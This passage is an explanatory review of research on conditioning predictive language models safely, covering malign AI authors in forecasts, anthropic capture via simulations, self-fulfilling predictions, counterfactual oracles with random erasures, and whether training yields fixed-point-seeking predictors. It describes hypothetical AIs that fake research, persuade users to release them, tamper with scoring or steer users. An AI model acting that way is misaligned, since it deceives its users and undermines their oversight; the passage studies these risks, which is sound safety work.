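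The floor depends on the predictor's beliefs, which its users may not know. If the predictor is uncertain about what other AI companies have built, it could assign quite a high probability to a malign AI already existing. It might also have learned enough about international politics to consider nuclear war almost impossible, and then a condition that its users thought fairly safe would be very dangerous. When users want to know about the future, they could first ask the predictor for its probabilities, but Hubinger and colleagues think this would be much harder for alternative versions of the present.

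How people use the forecasts also matters. Each odd action a company takes on a predictor's advice leaves evidence that makes it slightly more plausible that a manipulative AI is at work, so later requests have to be less strange. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects to many narrow ones.

When the floor is low, conditioning can still achieve a lot. Suppose people have a 10% chance of solving some problem in time, and the predictor gives a 1% chance to an AI that would fake a solution. Waiting works about 10% of the time, while asking the predictor for the solution produces a human one about 91% of the time, if the predictor can work one out. If the chance of the AI were 50%, the 91% would drop to 9%. The proposal draws on earlier work by Lucassen and colleagues, who also found that conditioning can do much better than hoping when the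 predictor puts the chance of an existing malign superintelligence well below 50%.

### Asking about a safer world

One remedy is to ask about a world in which AI is less likely to be powerful. Forecasting only the very near future leaves little time to build a dangerous system, but it also leaves people little time to do the research, so a breakthrough is even less likely to be human work. Users could instead give the predictor news of an event that slows AI development, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a severe solar flare or a nuclear war. The event can be one nobody wants, as long as it slows AI down a lot and the predictor doesn't assign it too low a probability.

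Suppose the predictor assigns a 20% probability to somebody building a malign AI within ten years that fakes a certain breakthrough. Otherwise, people have a 10% chance of achieving the breakthrough themselves. A user who asks for the breakthrough will get the AI's version about 71% of the time. Now suppose the user also conditions on an early disaster that has a probability of 1 in 100 and prevents anyone from building such an AI during those years. The only remaining threat is an AI that already exists, again with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that could fake both the disaster and the breakthrough. The human explanation has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so the AI's share drops to 9%. The chance that such an AI already exists limits the improvement, because no future event can rule it out.

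Users could lower the floor itself by using a predictor trained only on old text. It would start from the chance that a malign AI existed back then, which is presumably much smaller. But its developers would have to give up recent data and forecasts of the future, which could make it far less useful. If they included recent data and asked about an altered past, the data would conflict with the premise. For example, data up to 2022 shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on it might treat a report of one as fiction or as a sign that an AI had tampered with the record. The model might also treat its own existence as a fixed fact and forecast only pasts that lead to its creation.

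Users could also accept AI authors but try to make them friendly, by conditioning on a world where all the major developers build AI by some safer method. Hubinger and colleagues ask why developers who know a safe method wouldn't use it. One answer is that the condition can include things reality lacks, such as better coordination between companies or more thorough testing. It could also include news reports that a technique works, with only a vague description of it. If the predictor gives the technique some chance of working, the reports will raise that estimate, but if it gives the technique no chance, they will be evidence of a mistake or manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this approach needs a really good idea of how to align powerful agents, and they don't think anybody has one.

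They prefer it as a backstop, partly because predictors may forecast other predictors. Suppose researchers in the forecast world use their own predictor. To forecast what they publish, the first model has to forecast the second model's output, which may itself be a forecast of a third's. The chain has to end somewhere, possibly with an AI agent that pursues goals. That agent's text would then reach the first user through systems that were all only predicting. A condition about how people in these worlds build AI would give the user some influence over what is at the end of the chain.

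Filtering the training data changes the camera instead of the world. If developers removed everything that AI systems wrote, the model would read a lot about AI but never see its output. It might learn that its camera records only human work. However, even a few AI texts that slipped through would contradict this lesson, and developers don't know how to control what a model learns about the way they gathered its data. Hubinger and colleagues think a further objection may be fatal. A malign AI could get people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass the filter because humans wrote it.

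### Asking for less, or in smaller pieces

The floor matters less when users make more modest requests. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for the best work the model can do and nothing better. If a model can't solve alignment, asking for a full solution may get its best effort, but a more modest request would too, with less risk of an AI author. Developers could list increasingly unlikely conditions, measure the quality of the output for each, and stop when it no longer improves. This is probably the most practical of their suggestions, because it doesn't require an invented catastrophe or a perfect filter. But developers who hold back in this way may fall behind less cautious ones.

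A user could also ask the model how to condition it safely. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment, so a human author is more plausible. But the user still needs a reason to trust this first answer. The researchers whose work the model predicts might conclude that no safe method exists, and by then a careful company could have wasted its lead on building the model. Hubinger and colleagues add that research done now makes this approach safer, because it makes the model more likely to predict that people will succeed.

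Another option is to split a large project into parts and run many short forecasts side by side, each covering a brief period and needing only a moderately unlikely result. But if 100 independent runs each have a 1% chance of forecasting a deceptive AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If the uncertainty about whether such systems are likely lies with the users and not in the model's predictions, all the runs will be safe or all will be unsafe, and extra runs add no risk. Taking a majority vote over similar runs could also help, unless a single bad output is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking the computer that runs the model.

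Short runs can't replace long research unless later work can build on earlier results, and feeding one run's output into the next makes an AI author much more likely. In the first example, research that people would produce 1 time in 1,000 left a 9% chance of an AI author. If the user presents that research to a second run as already existing and asks for a further result that is just as unlikely, the combined condition has a probability of about 1 in 1,000,000, and the AI's share rises to 99%. The 1 in 1,000,000 estimate is a little generous, since a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The predictor may eventually infer that the research came from a predictor like itself. Hubinger and colleagues consider this inference dangerous even though it would be correct, because the model might not predict that such a predictor would be aligned.

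Training on the outputs has a similar effect, since it adds AI text to the data the model predicts. In imitative amplification, for example, people break a question into parts, a model helps answer them, and developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly, then repeat. Hubinger and colleagues think this might still work if the model only forecasts the end result of the process, because developers were going to get that result anyway. But if the model starts forecasting a malign AI at any stage, later stages could inherit the problem.

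Finally, users could accept that a malign AI might be the author and allow it to output only proofs that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues objected in 2023 that people know how to verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI. Computer-checked proofs now cover much more mathematics, but nobody knows how to state as a theorem that a plan for making AI safe will work. The other objection is that checking systems have weaknesses too, especially if people read the output.

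### Where human ability runs out

Even if all these remedies worked, they would only work for tasks that some conceivable group of people could do. When a user asks for more than that, the predictor can only attribute the work to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore don't claim to have a method for aligning arbitrarily capable systems. They hope that the first AI systems able to transform the world will fall below this limit, and that people can use them to work out how to align the next ones.

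Even below the limit, restricting the model to human authors has a drawback. Models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps and continuing from them. Hubinger and colleagues want the model to forecast human reasoning in these steps too, because a model asked for a good reasoner would otherwise be increasingly likely to predict an AI. But people divide problems into parts that suit people, and a model has different strengths and weaknesses. A user could ask for a human whose abilities resemble the model's, but such a person would seem a lot like an AI.

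Chatbots pose a more basic difficulty, because a good forecast of a helpful human assistant would claim to be human. Hubinger and colleagues suggest forecasting people who pretend to be AI systems, or having a second model rewrite the answers, though both make the condition stranger. Developers instead gave chatbots a character that people know is an AI. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) describes a present-day assistant as a language model that simulates this character, the Assistant. To the extent that the predictive picture applies to such systems, the model in every conversation is predicting the kind of author that the proposal was meant to keep out.

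### When the model suspects a simulation

A malign AI could also affect a predictor's forecasts without appearing in the forecast world. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. The predictor comes to suspect that its data come from a simulation, so it tries to forecast what whoever runs the simulation will show it next. A future malign AI could run many simulations of the predictor to encourage this suspicion, then influence the forecasts by choosing what happens in those simulations. The predictor might suspect this from the start, or might come to suspect it when given an unlikely condition, since lucky coincidences are easy to arrange in a simulation.

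Conditioning can't remove the model's suspicion that it is in a simulation, because anything a user makes it observe could also occur in one. The probability the model assigns to being in a simulation therefore sets another limit on how unlikely a request can be before a simulation becomes the likelier explanation. Asking for work from the past doesn't loosen this limit.

Hubinger and colleagues want to solve the problem through how the model represents its camera, the process that produces its data. One kind of predictor considers every process that could have produced the data, including simulations. The other represents a fixed, physical camera, such as whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. If that representation is correct, the predictor has no reason to forecast what a simulated camera would show. But training may find the first kind more easily. Developers could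 make the physical camera easier to learn by gathering data in a simple way, though Hubinger and colleagues expect that developers would have to inspect the model's internals to be confident that this had worked.

The people in a forecast might become suspicious too. If a company ran itself by repeatedly forecasting interviews with Bill Gates, the forecast Gates might notice that somebody was using his answers to run a company and conclude that he was in a simulation. It is unclear what he would do then. Hubinger and colleagues recommend conditions that would not seem odd to the people in the forecast.

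### How the proposal has fared

A year later, Hudson (2024), one of the proposal's five authors, reported in *The Case for Predictive Models* that reactions had been mostly positive but that the ideas had largely failed to catch on, and that even most of the authors had moved on to other work. Hudson partly blamed the paper's length, since it tried both to establish predictors as a research area and to explain how to condition them. Hudson still thought the case for working on predictors was as strong as ever, and pointed out that only this use of them requires them to handle invented worlds. People could, for example, draw up their own plans and ask a predictor only what would happen if they carried them out.

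A critic who commented on the post found the safety plan extremely dubious. Its advantage over ordinary training depends on users knowing exactly what condition they have set, which is hard to tell from a prompt. If they keep changing the prompt until the output looks better, they are selecting for whatever impresses them, much as reinforcement learning does. The critic also expected that useful models would have to understand that they are AI systems, and that developers restricted to conditioning would have to wait for larger and more dangerous models. In an example from 2024, when both models were hypothetical, GPT-6 might already speed up safety research tenfold with ordinary training, while conditioning might not do so until GPT-8.

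Hudson agreed with most of this for the models of the time, but expected developers to build the larger ones anyway and thought that training on human feedback would become riskier as models grew. The critic's point about prompts is harder to answer, because every remedy that relies on an invented world requires users to know how the predictor will interpret that world, and the ARC experiment shows that they can learn little about this from the output alone.

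The proposal's description of the dangers has stayed more relevant than its plan. Anthropic lists the 2023 paper as a forerunner of its own account of AI assistants. Another commenter on Hudson's post still considered it a huge problem that a purely predictive system might forecast the output of a deceptive one. That can happen whether or not anyone adopts the plan, because it requires only a capable predictor and a request for work that an AI is more likely to have done.

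## The conditioning proposal: ask about worlds the answer cannot affect

Even a forecast of purely human work can depend on the predictor's own answer. People in the forecast world may consult predictors too, and if they read this one's answer and act on it, the predictor has to forecast its own answer. Hubinger and colleagues treat self-fulfilling prophecies as a separate challenge, and most of their remedies amount to asking about worlds the answer can't affect.

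### What the training data leave open

A language model trains on existing text, which its predictions can't change, so training never rewards it for taking its own influence into account. Training doesn't penalise it for this either, because the data contain no case in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome but didn't. A model that allows for its influence can therefore have the same training loss as one that ignores it. The two differ only in use, when people act on their answers, and which one a developer gets depends on how training happens to generalise.

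Some of the training text might lead a model to consider the effects of its own predictions. People who make public forecasts often write about how their audience will react, and a model that learned this reasoning could apply it to itself. A close predecessor of the model may also have influenced part of the text, which would be close to self-reference.

Suppose the model does reason this way about the bank run from the first section. The chance of a run depends on what the newspaper prints, and the newspaper prints the model's forecast. One way to handle the recursion is to cut it off. The model starts with a guess (a prior) about what the newspaper will print, works out how depositors would react, takes the result as the new printed forecast, and stops after some number of rounds. With the same reaction function as before, this gives:

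| Initial guess | After one round | After two rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 10% |
| 70% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 90% |

Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows how the model would choose its prior. Here, two guesses 20 points apart lead to forecasts 80 points apart if the model continues for long enough.

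The model could also search directly for a forecast that stays correct once people have read it, which would mean choosing among 10%, 60% and 90%. Finding such a forecast exactly can take a lot of computation, but an approximate search would raise the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues consider this more dangerous than cutting the recursion off. As the scoring examples showed, even a myopic model would favour forecasts that lead to predictable outcomes if it maximised the accuracy of its answers. They don't assume that models will generally maximise accuracy, but they consider it plausible, and they note that a model maximising something unknown would be worse.

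### Worlds that only look good

Like Treutlein and colleagues, they fear that this preference would favour worlds without living people, because people are hard to predict. An obvious reply is that people wouldn't carry out a plan if the predictor told them it would end in catastrophe. People tend to prevent an avoidable disaster once it has been forecast, so the forecasts that come true should mostly be ones people are happy to go along with.

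Hubinger and colleagues answer that such a future only has to look good to the people who read about it. They don't expect people to judge the distant future well, since it is likely to be complex and unfamiliar. A model that selects self-fulfilling forecasts would then have an incentive to choose futures that are predictable and seem attractive.

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the proposal, were less worried about this in an earlier post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023). They point out that a forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. The model has no incentive to make it look even better if that wouldn't change what people do. This makes the model less likely to go to extremes in searching for forecasts that look attractive, but "good enough" can be a low bar, as in the earlier example, where shareholders sell on a forecast of a decline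 that none of them wants.

If developers rewarded forecasts that lead to good outcomes, they would have to specify which outcomes are good. A system that picks its outputs to bring about those outcomes is an agent, and the reason for using a predictor was to avoid building an agent.

### Answers that nobody reads

The first remedy adapts an older design by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the pessimistic assumption that theirs is arbitrarily intelligent and would talk its users into releasing it if that earned more reward. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

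1. A user asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random draw determines whether anyone will see the answer. With some small probability it stays hidden, which they call an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the true value of F is known and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

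The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only the erased cases count, so the best answer is E(F | erasure), the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. In those cases the answer can't affect F, so E(F | erasure, o) is the same for every o. The reaction function is now a flat line with a single fixed point, and the scoring rule rewards honesty again.

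The oracle doesn't know how the draw will turn out when it answers, so it gives the answer that would be best if nobody read it, although people usually do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) says that alternating between the two modes leaves the system unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, with people reading the answer in only one of them and the reward depending only on the other.

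Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that the same design works for a plain sequence predictor, which doesn't pursue rewards. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design as ordinary machine learning. The model keeps learning while in use, but only from questions that a random draw selects after the model has answered. If the model can't predict the draw, it can't behave well on training questions and differently on the rest. One commenter objected that the scoring program is a physical system, which a capable model might tamper with. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that such tampering can't happen.

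The oracle learns slowly because it gets no feedback on any answer that people read. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, users have to ask roughly a hundred questions for each training example and do without the hidden answer. They also have to make sure that the questions whose answers are hidden still get resolved. For example, an oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if, after an erasure, somebody who hasn't seen the forecast tests the treatment.

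Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If they do, the first oracle's best answer becomes a forecast of a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein expect users to find this rule hard to follow. People usually want answers to their questions, and if the draw hides an answer, they may rephrase the question or split it into parts. Doing so reveals information about the hidden answer, and training can again favour self-fulfilling answers.

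### Setting the draw as a condition

Hubinger and colleagues want a similar result from a model that has only learned to predict. The simplest condition would be that people in the forecast world ignore the model's output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI taking over.

A random draw gives people an innocent reason to ignore the model's output. The users commit in advance to discarding the output whenever a random number generator, perhaps one based on quantum physics, produces a certain number. The model's information includes this commitment. The users then condition the model on that number having come up, so it forecasts what happens next in a world where nobody reads its output.

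How well this works depends on what the model believes about the generator. Suppose the users commit to discarding one answer in 1,000, and the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a malign AI already existing. If the model is sure that the draw is random, a discard is equally likely with or without the AI, so learning that one was drawn leaves the AI's probability at 1 in 10,000. However, the users can supply only an observation, such as a record of the draw. If the model thinks that the AI would always rig the generator or fake the record, the AI's probability rises to 9%, just as it would for any other condition that rare.

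Users can choose the odds, though. If they discard one answer in ten, even an AI that always rigged the draw would have a probability of only 0.1%. Losing a tenth of their answers seems modest if the alternative is reading a manipulative AI's work. If users add other unlikely conditions to the draw, the combined probability still has to stay above the floor described in the previous section.

Using a number that is more likely to come up also gives people in the forecast world less reason to suspect they are in a simulation, because a one-in-ten result is not a remarkable coincidence.

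### Forecasts of the past

The second remedy is to ask only about times before the model gives its answer. No forecast can change what has already happened, so a model that knows it is forecasting the past should expect its answer to have no effect on the event. But if it mistook the date in the question for today's date, it might still allow for how readers would react. A condition that nobody reads the answer is more robust in this respect, because it should work whether or not the model believes its answer will go unread.

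Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the first, users ask only about the period between the model's last training data and its completion. The model has no data from that period to contradict the users' conditions, but the period is too short for people to do much research. In the second, users change something further back and ask how history would have continued. This could give researchers in the forecast world decades without powerful AI, and Hubinger and colleagues call it very promising if the model generalises well. The obstacle is again that the model has read about the real events.

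In both versions, the model can infer something about the period after its training data end from the fact that it exists. It may know roughly its size, design and amount of training data, and so infer that somebody went on to build a model like it. If users describe a past in which AI research stalled, it may forecast that research recovers in time for its own creation, after which it would be forecasting itself.

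Restricting questions to the period before the model's completion doesn't fully solve this, because the completion date can change with the condition. Suppose the training data end in January and the developers finish in June. If a question about April assumes a world with more computer chips, the developers in that world might finish in March, and people would be reading the model's answers by April. The model may also be unsure how long its own development took.

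Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this kind of failure might be tolerable. The model would choose forecasts that would come true in the altered world, where people react under different circumstances, and many of those forecasts wouldn't come true in the real world. A forecast that fulfilled itself in almost any world would still be dangerous.

### Ignoring one's own influence

It would be simpler if the predictor ignored the effects of its answer on every question, a property Hudson and Treutlein call consequence-blindness. An oracle has it when it ignores "any kind of relation between its world model and its prediction". Its model treats the rest of the world as the same whatever it answers, so only one answer is correct and it has nothing to choose between. Consequence-blindness is a property of the finished predictor, whereas the consequence-invariant training that Bengio, Richardson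 and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* restricts what may reward a predictor while it learns.

Asking about a different world doesn't guarantee consequence-blindness. Hudson and Treutlein compare a counterfactual question to asking somebody whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, a predictor could use its description of a world where nobody reads its answer to influence its readers in this one.

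A predictor that ignores its own influence can still run into the original problem. Hudson and Treutlein imagine one that accurately models the computer it runs on but doesn't identify that computer as the source of its own answer. To forecast events, it simulates the computer, which simulates another copy, and so on, until the process settles on a self-consistent answer. This answer is probably safer because it isn't chosen to satisfy a preference, but nobody knows which answer it will be.

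They suggest having the predictor forecast a world where a much simpler system's answers replace its own. If the simple system always put the chance of a bank run at 50%, the predictor would work out how depositors react to that and answer 47.6%, as in the first row of the table above. This gives a unique answer about a world close to the real one. The answer still depends on the simple system, as the second row shows, but developers can choose and inspect that system, unlike a prior hidden inside the model.

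Consequence-blindness is hard to specify because forecasts have many kinds of effects. People react to an answer, and other AI systems may anticipate it. The answer also affects which questions people ask next and how many. A predictor that maximizes its total lifetime score might steer its users towards a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes its total error might discourage them from asking anything. Another might make an honest forecast today and then use tomorrow's answers to make that forecast come true. All of these predictors could do equally well on historical data.

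For the same reason, developers can't easily train a model to ignore its own influence. They would need examples that reward this, and historical data contain none. Random erasures come closest, but they teach a model to forecast what happens when its answer goes unread, which it can do even if it has learned that people usually read its answers. Developers could also try to remove the model's knowledge that it exists and makes forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein think this would be safer but hard to do reliably, since a model might infer it from as little as the fact that machines can make predictions. They conclude that full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody knows how to make it more likely. Hubinger and colleagues add that developers might want a model with a particular decision theory (a rule for choosing), but that it seems extremely difficult to control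 which one a model learns, if it makes sense to say that a predictor has one.

### When another predictor is read

Hiding one predictor's answer does little if people can read a second predictor's forecast of that answer. In the extreme case, the second predictor's forecast is perfect, and depositors who read it react exactly as if they had read the original. The first predictor's answer then affects the bank, and several different answers would be self-fulfilling. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as one model's predictions being "reflected" by another, and they see no clean way to make a model ignore every situation of this kind.

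The second predictor does not have to forecast the first. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's prediction assumes that nobody reads its own answer but accounts for people reading the other's.

In the bank-run example, suppose the chance of a run is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast. A single counterfactual oracle then has only one correct answer, 30%. Now suppose there are two oracles, and that when one's answer is hidden, depositors react to the other's just as they reacted to the newspaper's forecast. If the second oracle predicts 30%, the chance of a run drops to 24.6%, so the first should predict 24.6%. The second should then predict 19.5%, and so on. The forecasts stop changing only when both are 10%, both are 60% or both are 90%. These are the newspaper's original three fixed points, even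 though each oracle now ignores its own influence completely.

A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points to a partial fix. The problem arises when each group makes its own draw, because each oracle then learns from cases in which people still read the other oracles' answers. If all the groups used the same draw, all the answers would be hidden together, and each oracle could go back to answering 30%. But this would work only if every group whose forecasts people read took part.

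Assuming that the oracle doesn't exist is no better. Hudson and Treutlein point out that if people in the forecast world want an answer badly enough and have no oracle, they will probably build one. The predictor then has to forecast the new oracle's answer. If that oracle also assumes that it doesn't exist, it has to forecast yet another oracle's answer, and the chain continues until it reaches a fixed point.

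Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that the forecast world probably must contain no powerful AI. Excluding only malign AI was enough to keep manipulative text out of a forecast, but it is not enough here, because a perfectly trustworthy predictor causes the same problem as a malign one just by publishing a good forecast. The stricter requirement also rules out their fallback of asking about a world where developers build AI by a safer method.

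To ask about a world without powerful AI, users would have to rely on the conditions from the previous section, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, with the same limit on how unlikely the condition can be. Developers couldn't train for this condition directly, because they can hide an answer at random and see what happens, but they can't make a randomly chosen question resolve in a world without AI. It is also unclear which systems would count as powerful AI. Hudson and Treutlein note that automated trading programs have already produced self-fulfilling predictions, and that people can talk each other into an asset bubble without any machine. A commenter on their post proposed asking about a world in which, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read an oracle's predictions. That world would resemble the real one more closely, and its people would have no reason to build another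 oracle.

Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about conditions under which people merely ignore the output, but somewhat more hopeful about conditions that remove other AI systems.

### Does the answer describe the right world?

Heitzig raises a different objection, which would apply even if all of this worked. Suppose a user asks how likely an event is, assuming that she never learns the answer. Reading the answer makes that assumption false, as she knew it would when she asked. If the event depends on what she comes to believe, the answer describes a different world from the one she is in. Heitzig directs this objection at proposals to ask only counterfactual questions, including the one by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *The Scientist AI*.

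Heitzig's example of the startup founder shows how large the error can be. Without any forecast, the founder's company has a 40% chance of success, so a counterfactual oracle would report 40%. But in Heitzig's model, once the founder and her investors have read "40%", the chance falls to about 31%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the cases in which nobody saw the forecast. When people did see it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, and people saw a forecast of 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error on hidden forecasts went to zero, but its error on the forecasts people saw did not. More training couldn't fix this, because even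 a perfect forecast of what a company would earn with the forecast hidden was too low once people saw it. For the company in this example, a forecast that people saw would have been correct only if it was 10.5.

How much a false assumption matters depends on the question. Under the conditioning proposal, users mainly ask the model for research, where a false assumption does little harm. A valid proof found in the forecast world is also valid in the real one. The same goes for an argument or an experimental design that users can check for themselves. Hudson and Treutlein say that a world without any AI systems might still produce useful alignment research, although it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the development of very powerful AI. Some research would suffer too, since people in such a world couldn't run experiments on the systems they were trying to make safe.

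For warnings, the unread answer may even be the better one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which proposes a variant where erasures happen only in the world the system uses for planning, notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because somebody acted on them. Suppose a city asks how likely a dam is to fail. An unread forecast might be 30%, which would lead the city to repair the dam. A self-consistent forecast has to account for the repair, so it might be 2%, provided the city would still repair the dam after reading such a low number. The 30% forecast gives the city a clearer reason to act.

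Users can also treat an unread forecast as a baseline and adjust it for their own reaction. This is easy when the reaction is weak. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a class of questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers, and Heitzig's objection does not apply to those. The adjustment is harder for the founder, because she would have to know how her investors will respond to "40%", and that may be much of what she wanted the oracle to tell her.

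## The case that ordinary training produces no chooser

The remedies described so far guard against a predictor that chooses whichever of several self-fulfilling answers suits it best. Some researchers doubt that ordinary training would produce such a system, including one who previously argued the opposite and then retracted that argument.

### An argument and its retraction

The online essay *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a system trained only to predict could end up behaving like an agent. In its example, training rewards a predictor for accurately forecasting what a camera in an AI lab will show, and researchers consult the forecasts when they decide whom to hire or what to study. A powerful enough system would learn that its forecasts affect the lab, so it would look for a forecast that stays true once people have read it. If there were several, it would give the one on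 which it scored best.

In the essay's example, two people in the lab, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. Bob asks the system what Alice will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him on an important issue, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, and the system would give the one whose outcome was simpler to predict, regardless of what that did to Alice and Bob. The author feared much worse results in a complex environment, such as a speech that makes everyone who hears it behave in a very predictable and self-destructive way.

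The author later added a note saying that this was wrong. Suppose a model forecasts A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each forecast comes true when people hear it. A then happens 70% of the time and B 30%, and training teaches the model to match those frequencies. If B is easier to predict, the model may already get the details right for B but not for A. Further training improves its account of A, but doesn't move probability from A to B. The author now expects a mixture of fixed points that reflects the model's learning bias, with more weight on simple ones. The mixture might look strange, but the model wouldn't have optimised it.

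A commenter supported this with an example in which a predictor is asked whether an event's chance is above 30%. The event has a 90% chance if the predictor answers "yes" and can't happen if it answers "no". Either answer is correct if the predictor always gives it, but only "no" removes all uncertainty about the event. Under the commenter's learning rule, which resembles gradient descent, the predictor starts by saying "yes" half the time. The event then happens 45% of the time, so "yes" is correct, and the rule moves the predictor 1% of the way towards always saying "yes". After many repetitions, the predictor almost always says "yes", although "no" would have given a lower loss. If it had started by saying "yes" less than a third of the time, the rule would have moved it towards "no".

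### Where a preference could come from

A calculation shows which kind of training the retraction applies to. The earlier model forecasts its own next word, with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, and is scored by log loss. Training adjusts p in whatever direction lowers the loss.

Suppose first that training treats the words the model has produced as fixed data. Each A then raises p in proportion to 1/p, and each B lowers it in proportion to 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.7, the average effect is

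0.7 × 1.43 − 0.3 × 3.33 = 0.

The rare Bs have a larger effect each time, which exactly makes up for their rarity. The same holds for any number of possible outputs y and any model parameters θ. If ∇ stands for the rate of change as the parameters change, then

E[∇ ln p(y)] = Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, training on its own output leaves the model where it is.

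Suppose training also accounts for how changing p changes the frequency of each word. It then minimises the entropy, whose slope is ln((1 − p)/p), or −0.85 at p = 0.7, so raising p lowers the loss. The whole effect comes from the change in frequencies, because an A adds 0.36 nats of loss and a B adds 1.20, and replacing a B with an A lowers the loss by the difference. Training would take p to 100%, or to 0% if p started below 50%.

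This second kind of training also produces the preference that *Predictors as Agents* described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text following A adds 2 nats of loss and the text following B adds only 0.5. Including the loss on A or B itself, the totals are 2.36 and 1.70 nats, so training moves probability from A to B, even though the model began by favouring A. Under the first kind of training, the split would on average stay at 70/30.

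Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, extended the distinction to forecasts that affect the world. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating how to adjust a model. In the stock example, where the chance of a decline was 0.3 + 0.5p, training with a stop-gradient on the outcome takes the forecast to the honest 60%, where it stays. Without the stop-gradient, training pushes the forecast to 100%, where the expected Brier loss is lower.

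Ordinary gradient descent on observed outcomes behaves as if the stop-gradient were there, even when the model's forecasts influenced those outcomes. Two common methods from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) do not behave this way. Policy gradients make an output more likely if it led to a good score, and Q-learning estimates the score of each possible output so that the system can pick the highest. Treutlein and Hudson note that both would lead to the best-scoring forecast, which Oesterheld and colleagues showed is almost never honest.

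### Which calculation fits which training

Developers of language models use several kinds of training, and the calculations give different answers for each:

| Training | Does the model affect what it is scored on? | Does training reward it for that effect? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a fixed corpus | No | No | The model matches the corpus |
| Further training on text it wrote | Yes | No | Random drift, or more certainty if the sampling favours likely words |
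| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Yes | Yes | The model moves towards outputs that score well |

The sceptics' case is strongest for pretraining, because the model can't change text that already exists. If A follows a phrase 20% of the time in the corpus, training moves the model's probability for A towards 20%, regardless of any preference the model might have.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested the zero-average result directly on text that the model wrote itself. When a language model trained in a single pass on exact samples of its own answers, its entropy barely changed over four rounds, from 0.292 to 0.296 nats. The model became steadily more certain under a more common procedure, which made two passes over samples drawn with a setting called top-p at 0.95. This setting keeps only the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. If a model gives A 96%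 and B 4%, the setting never draws B, so the model trains only on A. *Predictors as Agents* had suggested that any drift would probably favour A, the more common forecast. That is right for procedures like this one, but not for exact sampling, where the average change is zero.

A model's probabilities can change a lot even when their average change is zero. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die that is rolled ten times without showing a 2. If the die is then reweighted to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Similarly, if a developer kept refitting a two-word model to small samples of its own output, the model would eventually lose one of the words. If it started with word A at 70% and word B at 30%, A would survive 70% of the time and B 30%, regardless of which was easier to predict.

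Random drift can also make a model more certain without any reward for certainty. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that when a model trains on its own text, the average change in its parameters is zero, but the noise can still lower its expected entropy. For example, if p is equally likely to move from 0.7 to 0.6 or to 0.8, its average stays at 0.7, but the average entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.59 nats. A model that becomes more predictable after this training has not necessarily learned to seek predictability.

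Mixing in human text stops the drift. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies an idealised model that fits unlimited data perfectly in every round. If 10% of each round's text is human and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, and 1% of it remains after 44 rounds. If developers keep all the old machine text in the pool, the gap shrinks far more slowly, and each halving eventually requires the total number of rounds to grow about 1,000-fold. With no human text, the idealised model never changes.

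Hardt found something similar for predictions that influence people. If a click on a website depends 90% on how the system ranked an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. This supports the sceptics, since retraining amplifies whatever doesn't depend on the model. But it requires that something other than the model influence the outcome, and in pure self-prediction nothing else does.

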